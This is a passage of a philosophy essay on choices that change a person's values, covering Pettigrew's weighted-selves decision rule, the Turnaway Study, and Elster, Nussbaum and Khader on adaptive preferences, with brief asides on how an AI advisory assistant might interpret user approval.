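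Howard thinks Rawls went too far, because all values have causes. A child who hates piano lessons may come to love music only because her parents made her continue. By then she can explain what is good about music without mentioning the lessons. Her approval depends on the lessons but still seems to count for something, which is also a problem for Hare's simple diagnosis. The psychiatrist's patient is different if all she has is an implanted feeling of approval.

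Howard thinks the mistake is to consult only one possible future. Even the paper example works only because we assume that Harman would regret the film. If the alternative were an evening with an old friend, she would be glad of either choice, and her gladness about the paper wouldn't show that working was best. Howard therefore adopts a principle much like the one Harman left open: predicting that someone will reasonably be glad of an act justifies it only if we can also reasonably conjecture that they would have regretted its omission. When a deaf child would be glad of either decision, one option may still be better, but the parents have to decide on grounds other than his later attitudes.

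Howard tests this approach on a supposedly true story about an old French clown who fondly recalled that his father had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The clown would presumably also have been glad if his father had left his legs alone, so the two futures seem to tie again. Howard breaks the tie by discounting the clown's gladness as a possible adaptive preference, formed because his injuries left him few other careers. Without that discount, consulting both futures would not have been enough to condemn the father.

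### Which numbers to compare

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, concludes that this kind of reasoning is "always deeply mistaken", even for mundane choices such as whether to go for a run. He uses a different case to avoid the dispute about deafness. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She now strongly prefers to wait, but if she conceives immediately, she will love that child and prefer having had that child to having had any other.

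Pettigrew finds two faults in her reasoning if she decides not to wait. It ignores what she values now, and it compares the wrong future values. The teacher's table makes the second fault easier to see. If the teacher takes the consulting job, she will value it at 9 and teaching at 2, and she will be glad because 9 is more than 2. If she stays, she will value teaching at 8 and consulting at 3, and she will be glad for the same reason. But she will never lead one life with the values she would have in the other, so on Pettigrew's account the 2 and the 3 are irrelevant. She should compare the 9 with the 8, the values she would place on each life while leading it, and combine them with her present values of 5 and 6.

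Pettigrew assumes that Deborah would value her life equally highly with either child, so the future values cancel out and her present preference for waiting decides the matter. That gives the right answer, but Harman's case of Mary is harder for him. If the intensity of Mary's later preference counts as a higher value, the calculation could favour having a fifth child even though she knows she shouldn't. Pettigrew would need to show that strong attachment is different from high value, or give Mary's later self less weight.

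Pettigrew also gives an example that threatens the regret principle. A restaurant offers two menus, each starting with a pill that changes the diner's tastes. With illustrative numbers, the first pill makes him value lemon sorbet at 8 and chocolate ice cream at 10, and dessert is the sorbet. The second makes him value sorbet at −8 and chocolate at −7, and dessert is the chocolate. Whichever menu he takes, he will prefer chocolate, so the regret principle favours the second menu. Pettigrew thinks the diner should obviously take the first and eat a dessert he loves.

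This seems right about dinner, but the example works only if regret means comparing the two flavours. After eating the sorbet, the diner might wish he had chocolate in front of him without wishing that he had taken the other pill and hated his dessert. If regret means comparing the whole evenings, he doesn't regret his choice. Anyone who surveys people about their past decisions has to make the same distinction. The teacher could miss her old classroom and still not wish that she had stayed and become the person who would have been happy there.

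### People who endorse opposite outcomes

Harman describes a pregnant woman who knows that if she continues the pregnancy, she will love the child and be glad she continued. Harman notes that such a woman can expect to be glad whichever option she takes. The Turnaway Study, conducted in the United States, provides evidence about this pattern. Between 2008 and 2010, its researchers recruited 956 women who were seeking abortions at 30 clinics. Some had an abortion, while others were turned away because their pregnancies were past the clinic's limit. The researchers interviewed the women by phone about a week later and then every six months for five years. Because both groups had wanted abortions, their later answers show how people with similar initial wishes judge opposite outcomes.

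In *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion*, Rocca, Samari and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 667 women who had an abortion. At each interview, about 95% of those who took part said the decision had been right for them, given their situation. The researchers counted "don't know" as a no. A statistical model that allowed for drop-out and differences between the women put the figure at 97.5% after one week and 99.0% after five years, an increase that could be due to chance.

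Answers changed far more among the women whom the clinics turned away. The researchers asked 161 of them whether they still wished they could have had the abortion. Snyder (2024), who directs the anti-abortion organisation Secular Pro-Life, quotes the results from the research team's 2021 article. One week after the clinic turned them away, 65% said yes (59%) or didn't know (6%). That share fell to 12% by the first interview after the birth, 7% around the child's first birthday and 4% after five years.

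The two questions differ because a woman with a five-year-old can think that an abortion would have been the right decision and still not wish that she had had one. The article links the change partly to the women's growing bonds with their babies, the kind of attachment Harman describes. But most of the change had happened by the first interview after the birth, so some of it may have come from accepting what they could no longer alter. About a third of the women did not report the wish even in the first week.

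The sample also has gaps. Only 37.5% of eligible women agreed to take part, 85% of those completed the first interview, and 71% of that group gave an interview in the last two years, which leaves about 23% of all eligible women. Rocca and colleagues found that, among women who had abortions, those who stayed in the study had given much the same answers at the start as those who left. This is reassuring, but we can't tell from it whether anyone changed her mind after leaving. The 4% figure is also imprecise, since 4% of 161 women is only about six people.

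Diana Greene Foster, who led the study, described the women who had been turned away as eventually reconciling themselves to parenting, and thought that other findings mattered more. Snyder objects that the researchers treat one group's approval as a sound verdict and the other's as a way of coping. Large majorities came to accept opposite outcomes, so the numbers alone don't show which reading is right. Someone who cites only one group's approval as proof that its outcome was better has to explain why the other group's doesn't count.

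Other measures do distinguish the groups. ANSIRH's *Introduction to the Turnaway Study* (2022), by the University of California group that ran the project, reports that being turned away almost quadrupled the odds of a household income below the poverty line. The women who gave birth also reported more chronic pain, and two of them died of pregnancy-related causes, so later interviews could not include their judgments. The two groups' mental health was similar within six months to a year. Snyder points out that their incomes and employment had also become similar by the end of the study. None of these measures addresses the moral status of the fetus, which is central to the public dispute.

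### What an adviser can learn from approval

Approval is evidence of good advice only to the extent that people are more likely to give it after good advice than after bad. Suppose an assistant helps people plan their evenings, and 90% of users approve the next day if the advice was good and 30% if it was bad. If the developer initially thinks good and bad advice are equally likely, one user's approval raises the probability of good advice from 50% to 75%.

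Now suppose the advice concerns a choice that creates strong attachments, so that 98% of users approve after good advice and 90% approve after bad advice. One user's approval then raises the probability that the advice was good from 50% to only about 52%. Regret is much more informative, because it follows good advice 2% of the time and bad advice 10% of the time. One user's regret raises the probability that the advice was bad from 50% to about 83%.

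To estimate such percentages, a developer needs a way to recognise good advice without relying on approval. Users' reasons for approving can help. If the teacher takes the consulting job and says a year later that she is glad because she loves to win, her approval is little evidence that the advice was good, because the job gave her that desire. If she is glad because her salary pays for her mother's care, which she already wanted before she left, she is citing a reason she could have recognised at the time.

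An assistant could therefore ask her, before she decides, what would count as the move going well, and later compare her answer with what happens. The evidence for the move would then not come only from approval that the job itself produced. But the comparison would rely entirely on her old values, so it would leave out anything worthwhile that she could learn to appreciate only by living her new life, as the child did with the piano.

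## Choosing a career that reshapes one's values: weighing present and future selves

A natural compromise is to count both the teacher's old values and her new ones. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew turns this into a general rule for making decisions.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has been offered a place on a police training programme and a post as a conservation officer with her local council. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job would suit her because it leaves some room for self-direction, although she would mostly follow protocols written by others. Police work leaves very little room, and with her current values she would find it frustrating. But she knows people tend to take on values that fit their work. Pettigrew cites research suggesting that police training itself makes recruits value conformity more, rather than just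 attracting people who already do. If Aneri joins, she will probably come to fit police work slightly better than she now fits conservation. Conservation work would leave her values as they are, which makes her case simpler than the teacher's.

### Three attempts to avoid the conflict

One response is to deny that Aneri's values would change at all. Someone who enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays should order chocolate for Friday, and nobody would think she had conflicting values. She wants a taste she enjoys, and only the flavour that provides it changes. Pettigrew calls this the Unchanging Utility Solution, a utility being a number for how much a person values an outcome. Applied to Aneri, it holds that she always values one thing, which is getting what she prefers at the time. To assess a career, she would work out how well each moment of it satisfies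 the preferences she has at that moment, and add up the results. (An AI system whose objective sums a user's satisfaction over time would follow the same recipe.)

Pettigrew accepts this for ice cream but not for careers. It requires Aneri to join the police, because she would be slightly better satisfied as a police officer with police values than as a conservation officer with her present ones. The answer would be the same however much her values had to change and however small the gain, so her present values would hardly matter. The sum also leaves out goals that take time. Chinara, another of his characters, very much wants to have written a novel, but after years of work she would lose that desire on finishing. She would never have what she wanted while she still wanted it, so the project adds nothing to the sum, yet writing the book would hardly be irrational.

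Aneri could instead consider which values she would like to have. A man who prefers to remain childless may wish he were someone who wanted children, and under the Utility of Utility Solution he should follow that wish. But such wishes often change along with the values they are about. He might be glad to want children if he became a parent, but glad not to want them if he stayed childless. He would then have two sets of wishes to choose between, and appealing to a further wish about those wishes would raise the same problem again. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the wish should take priority over the preference. Someone who enjoys reality television and wishes he enjoyed Handel could become consistent by learning to love Handel or by dropping the wish.

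Strohmaier (2021), reviewing the book for *The Philosophical Quarterly*, suggests that this idea deserves more than the three pages it gets. That seems fair, because the teacher's wishes about her own values could help distinguish a change she would welcome from one that would merely happen to her.

The One True Utility Solution treats changes of value as changes of belief. On this view, if Aneri comes to value conformity more, she has become more confident that conformity is more valuable. She could then defer to her later values if she expected to be better informed. This solution requires objective facts about whether self-direction is better than conformity, or a life among books better than one in nature, and about exactly how much better. Pettigrew finds that implausible, though he grants that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger.

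### The weighted average

Pettigrew's own answer, the Aggregate Utility Solution, treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. The present self is like the chief executive of a company, who decides on everyone's behalf until a successor takes over. She should choose the option a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)]

Here s is one way things might turn out, including how the person's values would develop, and P(s | a) is the probability her present self gives to s, supposing she chooses a. U₁(s) to Uₙ(s) are the values that her selves at different times place on the life she leads in s. The weights α₁ to αₙ sum to 1.

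The formula uses only the present self's beliefs but every self's values. Pettigrew argues that all beliefs aim at truth, so if the present self makes the best use of her evidence, including evidence about what she will later believe, her other selves have no cause for complaint. Values have no common aim, so a self whose values she left out could complain of unfairness.

He takes an average because a compromise should lie no further from the members' views than necessary. If three friends value an evening of darts at 6, 9 and 3, a group value of 1 would be absurd, since 4 is closer to all three values. He uses this idea to argue for weighted averages in particular.

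In his worked example, Aneri now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she became a police officer, she would value police work at 10. If she became a conservation officer, she would still value conservation at 5. For simplicity, he leaves out her past selves and gives her present self weight α and her future self weight 1 − α. Joining the police then scores 3α + 10(1 − α), while conservation scores 5 whatever the weights. Under this rule, she should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 71%, which includes the case where her present values have twice the weight of her future ones.

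The teacher's choice is closer. If w is the weight on her present self, the scores are:

- Take the job: 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w
- Stay: 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w

The job scores higher only if the weight w is below one half. When w is 0.4, it scores higher by 7.4 to 7.2, and when w is 0.6, it scores lower by 6.6 to 6.8. Only the weight differs between the two calculations, so an assistant that chose it for her would in effect be choosing her career.

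### What might fix the weights

Pettigrew finds almost no rational limits on the weights, so the second half of his book offers considerations a person might reasonably use to set them. These considerations share an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what often matters in ethics is how closely two selves are connected, rather than whether they belong to the same person.

Pettigrew describes three kinds of connection between a person's past, present and future selves. First, a past self may have made sacrifices that benefit the present self. He compares this to a woman deciding whether to go to university, whose late grandmother gave up her own pursuits to educate her and hoped she would go. It seems reasonable for the woman to give that hope some weight. Second, selves can share memories, beliefs and experiences, and because these connections fade over time, a person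 might give less weight to her distant future selves. Third, selves can share values, so a later self who cares about very different things would count for less.

Giving all of a person's selves equal weight would be simpler, but people who had to do this might feel alienated from their own decisions. Equal weights can also favour giving in to a bad society. Suppose a dissident's past and present selves value life under an oppressive government at 2, and all her selves would value life under a slightly reformed one at 4. Campaigning for the reform scores 4. If she instead trains herself to like the government as it is, the average is (2 + 2 + k)/3, where k is the value her future self places on that life. Under equal weights, she should therefore stop campaigning if k is more than 8.

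The result also depends on how many selves the teacher counts. Pettigrew notes that people usually choose careers early, when most of their selves are still to come. If she counted each of the next forty years as a separate self and gave each the same weight as her present self, w would be 1/41 and the job would score almost a full point higher than the alternative.

Parfit's case of the Russian nobleman is a reason to resist this. In Pettigrew's retelling, Pyotr is a young socialist count who will inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants who farm them. He signs a document that will transfer the land when his father dies, and that only his wife, Anna, can cancel. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later, he has lost his own ideals and asks her to cancel the document. Parfit thinks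 Anna should refuse. Someone who receives a promise can normally release the other person from it, so Parfit infers that in an ethically important sense the older Pyotr is not the man to whom she made the promise.

The case is persuasive, but perhaps because most readers want the peasants to have the land. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, tests this by reversing a milder case. Fernando can irrevocably commit 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should make the commitment. Fernanda wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity when she retires. If each self's values are weighted by its closeness to her present self, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable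 to give the retired Fernanda's values more weight, because they are morally better.

The same reversal weakens Parfit's case. If a greedy young count made Anna promise never to let him give the land away, and he became generous at fifty, few people would want her to hold him to it. So the weights can't depend only on closeness to one's present values. But comparing the two selves morally won't help the teacher much, since neither consulting nor teaching in a small town would make her a clearly worse person.

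### Selves that are easy to please

A single very large value can dominate a weighted average. Suppose consulting would make the teacher so enthusiastic that she came to value it at 50 instead of 9. The job would score 5w + 50(1 − w) = 50 − 45w, while staying would still score 8 − 2w. Consulting would then score higher whenever w is below 42/43, or about 98%, even if her present self held 97% of the weight. An adviser who followed the rule with fixed weights would tend to recommend whichever option made people most delighted with their lives afterwards, even if that option were becoming a vampire.

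Pettigrew answers that the weights should vary. As a later self's values become more extreme, they move further from the present self's, so the later self should get less weight. He expects this lower weight to offset the more extreme values, but whether it does depends on how quickly the weight falls, which he doesn't specify.

Suppose a later self's weight is inversely proportional to how much more she values her life than the present self does. In the original table, the consultant values the job 4 points more than the present self does, and the settled teacher values staying 2 points more. The consultant therefore gets half the weight of the settled teacher. If these weights are 0.2 and 0.4, the scores are:

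- Take the job: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8
- Stay: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8

Staying wins by one point, the same margin by which the present self already preferred it. Under this discount, each later self adds the same 0.8 to her own option, so the later selves cancel out. Raising the 9 to 50 makes no difference, but only because the later selves no longer affect the decision.

If the weight falls more slowly than this, a high enough value for her later love of the job will still outweigh her present preference, and if it falls faster, the job counts for less the more she would love it. A better discount might let a later self's influence grow up to some ceiling. But somebody would have to set that ceiling, and it would determine the strongest present preference that a later self could override.

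Discounting future selves by their distance from the present self also ignores how their values changed. A teacher who becomes a consultant could end up just as far from her present self whether she learned what is good about the work or the firm conditioned her to love anything it asked of her. Pettigrew suggests that people might give no weight to selves with impermissible values, such as approval of oppression, but a love of competition is hardly impermissible.

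### Putting two selves on one scale

These calculations assume that the teacher's 5 and the consultant's 9 are on the same scale. The standard method measures how much someone values an outcome by the risks she would take to get it. Her best outcome is assigned a value of 1 and her worst a value of 0. An outcome has a value of 0.7 if she is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. But the 1 and the 0 are arbitrary, and doubling or halving every number describes the same preferences.

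The choice of scale can decide which option scores higher. Halving the consultant's row in the teacher's table, to 4.5 for the job and 1 for staying, does not change her preferences as a consultant. But the job now scores 5w + 4.5(1 − w), which is never more than 5, while staying never scores less than 6, so staying wins at every weight.

Pettigrew considers several ways to establish a common scale. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that one person imagine being each of the others and rank the results, but this is hardest to do in a transformative choice. Another method assigns 1 to each person's best outcome and 0 to their worst. It implies that a man who imagines increasingly horrible tortures comes to value his lemon ice cream more. A third method, which Pettigrew adapts from the philosopher Jacob Ross, looks for two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves. Aneri might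 suggest eating chocolate ice cream and eating vanilla, but a full description of either outcome includes her career, and joining the police would change how much she values every outcome described that way.

Pettigrew's own method compares differences in value. After joining the police, Aneri might judge that she now values being an officer more than she used to, by as much as the difference she once saw between two other outcomes. Two such judgments are enough to place her new values on her old scale. He thinks it reasonable to expect people to make these judgments, and people do say such things.

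However, Aneri's later self is best placed to make these judgments, and Aneri has to decide beforehand. She would have to rely on comparisons by serving officers, whose memories may be unreliable. A teacher who becomes an officer and comes to see her old hesitation as timid, for example, may underestimate how much she once cared about her pupils. Her new values would then affect the scale she uses to compare the two careers as well as the scores she gives them.

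Even a single self's values may be imprecise. Strohmaier and Messerli note in *Preference Change* (2023) that a person is unlikely to have a definite preference between every pair of options, and Pettigrew acknowledges that exact utilities are a strong assumption. A little vagueness has a large effect in a close case. If the teacher could say only that she would come to value the job between 8 and 10, the weight at which the verdict changes could be anything from 0 to two thirds.

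### When the description changes the verdict

The rule can also give different answers to the same choice, depending on how finely a person describes the outcomes. Pettigrew takes this problem from the philosopher Matthias Hild and illustrates it with two friends, Maura and Noni. They can stay at home, which both value at 0, or see a film called *Washington*, which might be a biography of the president or a modern political drama. Maura would value the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75% sure it is the biography. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75% sure it is the drama. Each of them values seeing the film at 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1, so the average is also 1 and they should go. But if they first average their values for each kind of film, the biography and the drama are each worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and they should stay at home.

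A single person can face the same reversal if her beliefs and tastes will change together. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who may turn out introverted or extroverted. Not adopting scores 1, while adopting scores 2 if he describes the outcome only as being Sophie's parent, but 0 if the description includes her personality.

He replies that people should describe the outcomes in enough detail that nothing else would matter to any past, present or possible future self. This makes the verdict stable, but it is hard to do before a transformative choice. The teacher would need to list everything a consultant might care about, including things that have never occurred to her. If an assistant left one of them out, it might recommend the wrong career even if it correctly estimated every value it considered.

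Verdicts can also change over time, because a different self becomes the present one. With 60% of the weight on her present self, the teacher should stay at the school. Suppose she tries consulting for a year anyway and her values change as she expected, so that she now values consulting at 9 and teaching at 2. If she would value teaching at 8 again after going back, then continuing scores 9 and returning scores only 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The rule that favored staying at the school now favors staying in consulting, which complicates Ullmann-Margalit's suggestion of trying out a new life first.

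Pettigrew accepts that someone whose weights shift can make a series of choices that each look right at the time, yet end up with less of something she wanted throughout. He denies that this makes her irrational, because she has no single, lasting set of values by which to judge the whole series.

### Lasting ideals and a disappointing novel

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, argues instead that what a person should do for his own good depends on how he would feel about each life while leading it, not on how he would feel about a life he never led. He draws this conclusion from the case of someone who would regret either marrying or staying single. Applied to the teacher's table, this view seems to count only the 9 and the 8 and give her present self no weight. She should then take the job, provided that the two numbers are on a common scale.

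In his 2007 paper, however, Bykvist describes ideals, which are desires about the future that a person holds whether or not she expects to keep them. Most people want ice cream tomorrow only if they will still feel like it then, but Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he has by then become dishonest and lazy. The teacher's commitment to her pupils may be an ideal. If so, the prospect that she would stop caring about them is no reason to discount her commitment, because part of what she now wants is to keep caring.

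Pettigrew adapts Bykvist's marriage case in the story of Cheragh, who has been planning a great novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the book would meet her present standards but not her new ones. Whether she writes it or not, she will wish she had chosen otherwise. Pettigrew thinks such self-frustrating choices pose no special problem.

An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose Cheragh now values having written the novel at 7 and not having written it at 4, and would keep these values if she didn't write it. If she does write it, she will come to value having written it at 3 and not having written it at 5. With weight w on her present self, writing scores 7w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 4w and not writing scores 4, so she should write the book if w is more than a quarter. The calculation doesn't use the 5, just as it didn't use the 2 and the 3 in the teacher's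 table. On Bykvist's view, she would compare the 3 with the 4 and not write the book.

The prospect of regret plausibly shouldn't settle Cheragh's decision. The rule measures how well a life meets a later self's standards, regardless of whether those standards have risen or fallen. Cheragh will think less of her book because she will have become a better judge of novels, and the rule treats that improvement as a drawback. For the same reason, it treats the consultant's boundless enthusiasm as a benefit.

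### How much guidance the rule gives

Burri's main objection is that the rule gives little practical help. It requires only that the weights add up to 1, so Fernando can't use it to decide whether to commit his pension. Once he has decided, he can nearly always find weights that justify the decision. Burri thinks the rule has some use as a check, because a choice that no weights could justify deserves a second look. She also finds the considerations in the second half of the book helpful. But anyone can add others, such as the moral quality of a self's values, and the considerations may interact in ways that no formula captures. She still recommends the book to people who want guidance, because she doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

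Pettigrew had already conceded much of this in a 2021 blog post. He argues there that people have something like a moral duty to give some weight to the future selves their decisions affect, and to the past selves whose sacrifices have benefited them. Beyond that, he sees "a lot of wiggle room". Someone may rationally adopt a child they don't now want because of the weight they give their future selves, just as they may rationally vote against their own narrow interests because of the weight they give other people.

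An adviser can still calculate the weight at which the better choice changes. It could tell Aneri that conservation is the better choice only if her present values deserve more than about 71% of the weight, and tell the teacher that her threshold is 50%. Each could then decide whether her present values deserve more than that, without the adviser setting the weight for her. But she would have to decide using her present values, which would give her present self more influence over the outcome than the weight alone suggests.

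## Wanting less because less is available: adaptive preferences

Pettigrew's rule counts the values a person holds at each time, whatever caused her to hold them. This is a problem if she is content with her life only because she gave up hoping for a better one. Suppose the consulting firm turns the teacher down, and within a month she has decided that consulting is a shallow way to live. She would now score the school very highly, and both the rule and a survey would count her contentment the same as anyone else's.

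The philosopher Jon Elster named this kind of preference after the fable of the fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes and declares them sour (*Sour grapes*, 1982). The fox doesn't want the grapes, but only because he can't have them. Yet if only preferences matter, keeping them from him does no harm. Elster was criticising utilitarianism, which on his account holds that society should satisfy people's wants as far as possible. He asks why wants should settle the choice between options if the available options have already shaped those wants. The question applies equally to anyone who uses approval as a standard.

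### The fox and the Stoic

For Elster, an adaptive preference forms without the person's awareness. Someone who misses a promotion might tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking about the facts. He might decide that the top job isn't worth having, which is an adaptive preference. Or he might notice his frustration and set about enjoying the leisure that a lesser job allows, which Elster calls character planning. Stoics and Buddhists use this method. Unlike the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, a person who plans his character changes his preferences knowingly.

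Character planning usually makes a person value what he has more highly, whereas adaptation usually makes him think less of what he can't have. A husband in an imperfect marriage might do the first by focusing on his wife's good points, or the second by dwelling on the faults of the women who rejected him. Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) prefaces its chapter on adaptation with the prayer for serenity to accept what one cannot change, courage to change what one can, and wisdom to know the difference. People whose preferences adapt may gain the serenity without the wisdom, and they tend to end up wanting less than they could get.

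Learning can also change what a person wants. Elster borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a farm labourer prefers the countryside even though factories pay better. If he moves to the city and comes to prefer it, he may have learned what city life offers, or he may just have got used to it. Elster would tell these apart by sending him back to the countryside. If he learned something, he should go on preferring the city, but if he adapted, he will come to prefer the countryside again.

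In the last section's example, the teacher would come to love consulting after a year at the firm, and would love teaching again if she went back. By Elster's test, both changes look like adaptation. He thinks such preferences give no guidance about which situation is better, since each situation produces a preference for itself. Learned preferences deserve extra weight because they come from someone who knows both situations. Elster acknowledges that the test isn't conclusive. An addict's new preference may also survive a return to his old surroundings, and people can lose a learned preference for other reasons.

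Elster offers two further tests that don't require moving anyone. One is freedom to do otherwise. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it or not, and knows this, a lack of alternatives cannot have produced the want. The other test compares rankings. Suppose a person ranks everything he can imagine while one set of options is open to him, and again when a different set is open. If his preferences are autonomous, there should be no pair x and y for which

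x P₁ y and y P₂ x

where P₁ means "strictly preferred under the first set of options" and P₂ means the same under the second. Preferences may fade into indifference, or indifference may grow into preference, but they should not reverse. Elster imagines a free man who would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and rather a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he would most like to be a guard, even ahead of being free. If imprisonment had only made him indifferent between freedom and captivity, and he still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would credit him with a truly Stoic self-mastery.

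Elster proposes this condition tentatively, and it seems too strict, because learning also reverses preferences. A labourer who expected to hate the city but found that he loved it would fail the condition. A reversal is a good reason to ask how the preference changed, but it doesn't prove that anything went wrong.

### Contentment without clean water

In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. They were severely malnourished, and their village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this. They knew no other way to live, and did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. After the programme, they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum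 asked what had changed most, they said that they were cleaner now.

They were also much more discontented. A satisfaction survey would have rated the programme a failure, yet by Nussbaum's account the women were happy with the improvements and wouldn't have chosen to go back. Their later approval can't justify the programme by itself, because the programme set out to change how they saw their lives. Nussbaum knows that critics accuse such programmes of brainwashing, and she needs another answer to them.

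Elster found the same pattern in the Industrial Revolution. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that villagers value their life before industrialisation at 6. Afterwards they value their new life at 5, the old one at 2, and a more prosperous life they can't yet have at 9. They are less satisfied but don't want to return. Adding up satisfaction favours the old life by 6 to 5. Elster rejects this result because he doesn't believe the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. If it did, he suggests, we could solve social problems with large doses of tranquillisers.

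Sen distrusts reported contentment because it can be lowest among people who are relatively well off. Nussbaum recounts his example, a survey by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6% described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". Yet Indian widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition, so an official who trusted these answers would have helped the widowers first.

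Nussbaum adds that the gap may also have arisen because men whose wives had looked after them complained more once the care stopped. Some widows may also have known they were ill and not said so. Nussbaum observes that oppressed women often speak differently to people they trust. The survey is therefore good evidence that self-reports can mislead, but weaker evidence that the widows' preferences had changed.

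People can put up with a situation without endorsing it. Jayamma, another woman in Nussbaum's book, worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She didn't protest because she knew protesting would change nothing. Some philosophers conclude that women in such conditions preferred something better all along and needed only to learn how to get it. This is plausible for Vasanti, who spent years with an abusive husband and always thought the abuse was bad, though she saw it as part of what women had to put up with. It is less plausible for the women of Andhra Pradesh, who didn't think they lacked anything.

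### What makes such a preference suspect

Elster objects to the way these preferences form. Nussbaum replies that people drop hopeless ambitions in this way all the time, and are often better off for it. As a child, she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Other children want to be basketball stars but don't grow tall enough. They give up these dreams because they can't achieve them, usually without deliberately trying to change their characters, and nobody should urge them to keep trying. Elster's account also misses some of the worst cases, because it describes people who abandon a desire they once had, as the fox did with the grapes. A woman who has never known clean water has no earlier desire to abandon. Sen's examples include this kind of lifelong habituation.

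Giving up a hopeless wish can be sensible. La Fontaine ends his version of the fable, which Elster quotes at the head of his chapter, by asking whether the fox didn't do better than to complain. Some philosophers go further and argue that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes these from the rest. An injured dancer may come to love teaching dance and, on reflection, be glad that she does. It would be strange to call this preference defective because her injury led to it.

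Her appraisal is convincing because the injury changed her prospects but not her standards. It would be much less convincing if the same process had shaped both. Nussbaum quotes John Stuart Mill's claim that men turned "the whole force of education" to making women regard submission as their ideal. A woman who had absorbed that ideal could examine her submissiveness carefully and still approve of it.

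Nussbaum would judge a preference by what is wanted. In her view, giving up opera is harmless, but it matters when someone stops wanting nutrition, clean water or bodily integrity, because people have a right to these. She includes them in a list of central capabilities and asks only that people be able to enjoy them, so she does not object when someone with plenty of food chooses to fast. She also gives some weight to what people want, counting it in favour of her list that people who have lived both with and without these goods tend to want them.

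A harder case is someone who gives up the ability itself. Suppose a woman enters an enclosed convent at forty, after a long career and years of thought, and takes permanent vows. She keeps the legal right to leave, but thirty years later she may lack the money, work or friends outside that she would need to use it. She wants the same life as a woman whose family put her in the convent at fifteen and who has come to like it. To tell them apart, we need to know how each came to want that life. The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo raises a related objection to Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences. She argues that such an account owes people two kinds of respect, and that Nussbaum's shows them only one because it relies on a theory of what is good for them.

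Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) blames people's circumstances. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she treats oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably among limited options, and she avoids blaming either their autonomy or their cultures. She defines a troubling preference as one that conflicts with basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that we can expect the person to give up after scrutinising it in better conditions. The last criterion suggests a practical test. If the kiln offered Jayamma equal pay and a chance of promotion, her choice would soon show whether she preferred the old arrangement.

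Nussbaum's discussion of Richard Brandt includes a case that is difficult for this test. A woman wrote to an American newspaper's advice column about her husband, who had grown up without a father during the Depression and later became quite wealthy. He still bought second-hand clothes and ate stale bread to save for his old age, which made his family unhappy. A test that looked only at whether his preference changed when his conditions improved enormously would not count it as adaptive, even though deprivation seems to have produced it. Khader could reply that the man might still give up the preference if someone got him to examine it.

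The labourer raises the opposite difficulty. He might lose his love of the countryside after two years of comfortable city life, but if he would recover it after two years back on the farm, the change shows only that he adapts easily. Someone also has to decide which conditions count as better, and Khader uses a view of flourishing to do this. In some cases, which conditions are better is the point in dispute, as it was for Harman and Howard over the deaf child.

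### Bad for her then, good for her now

These accounts all ask whether a preference is bad for the person who has it. Terlazzo argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017) that the answer can depend on the time from which we judge the preference. A transformative experience may leave someone with an adaptive preference for a life that is best for the person she has become, even though her earlier self might have done better to undergo a different transformation.

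Suppose an eighteen-year-old wants to be a doctor, but the universities in her country admit only men. She marries instead, and at forty she loves her life at home and has no wish to practise medicine. On an illustrative common scale, she now values her home life at 7 and a medical career at 2. Had a university admitted her, she would have become a doctor who valued her career at 9. Home is therefore better for her at forty, but at eighteen, when she could still have become either woman, medicine was better by 9 to 7.

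The two comparisons concern the same preference and don't contradict each other. But whether the preference is bad for her depends on which time we choose for the comparison, so even after calling it "adaptive" we still have to decide whose endorsement counts. The label does make that question easier to answer, because different decisions call for different times. A government can open its universities to today's eighteen-year-olds without telling the forty-year-old that she should want something else. An adviser who first meets her at forty should help her as she is now. But an adviser who talked her out of medicine at eighteen can't defend that advice by pointing to her contentment at forty, because the better life was still open to her when he gave it. An AI assistant that advises the same person for years would be in both advisers' positions.

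### An assistant that narrows a life

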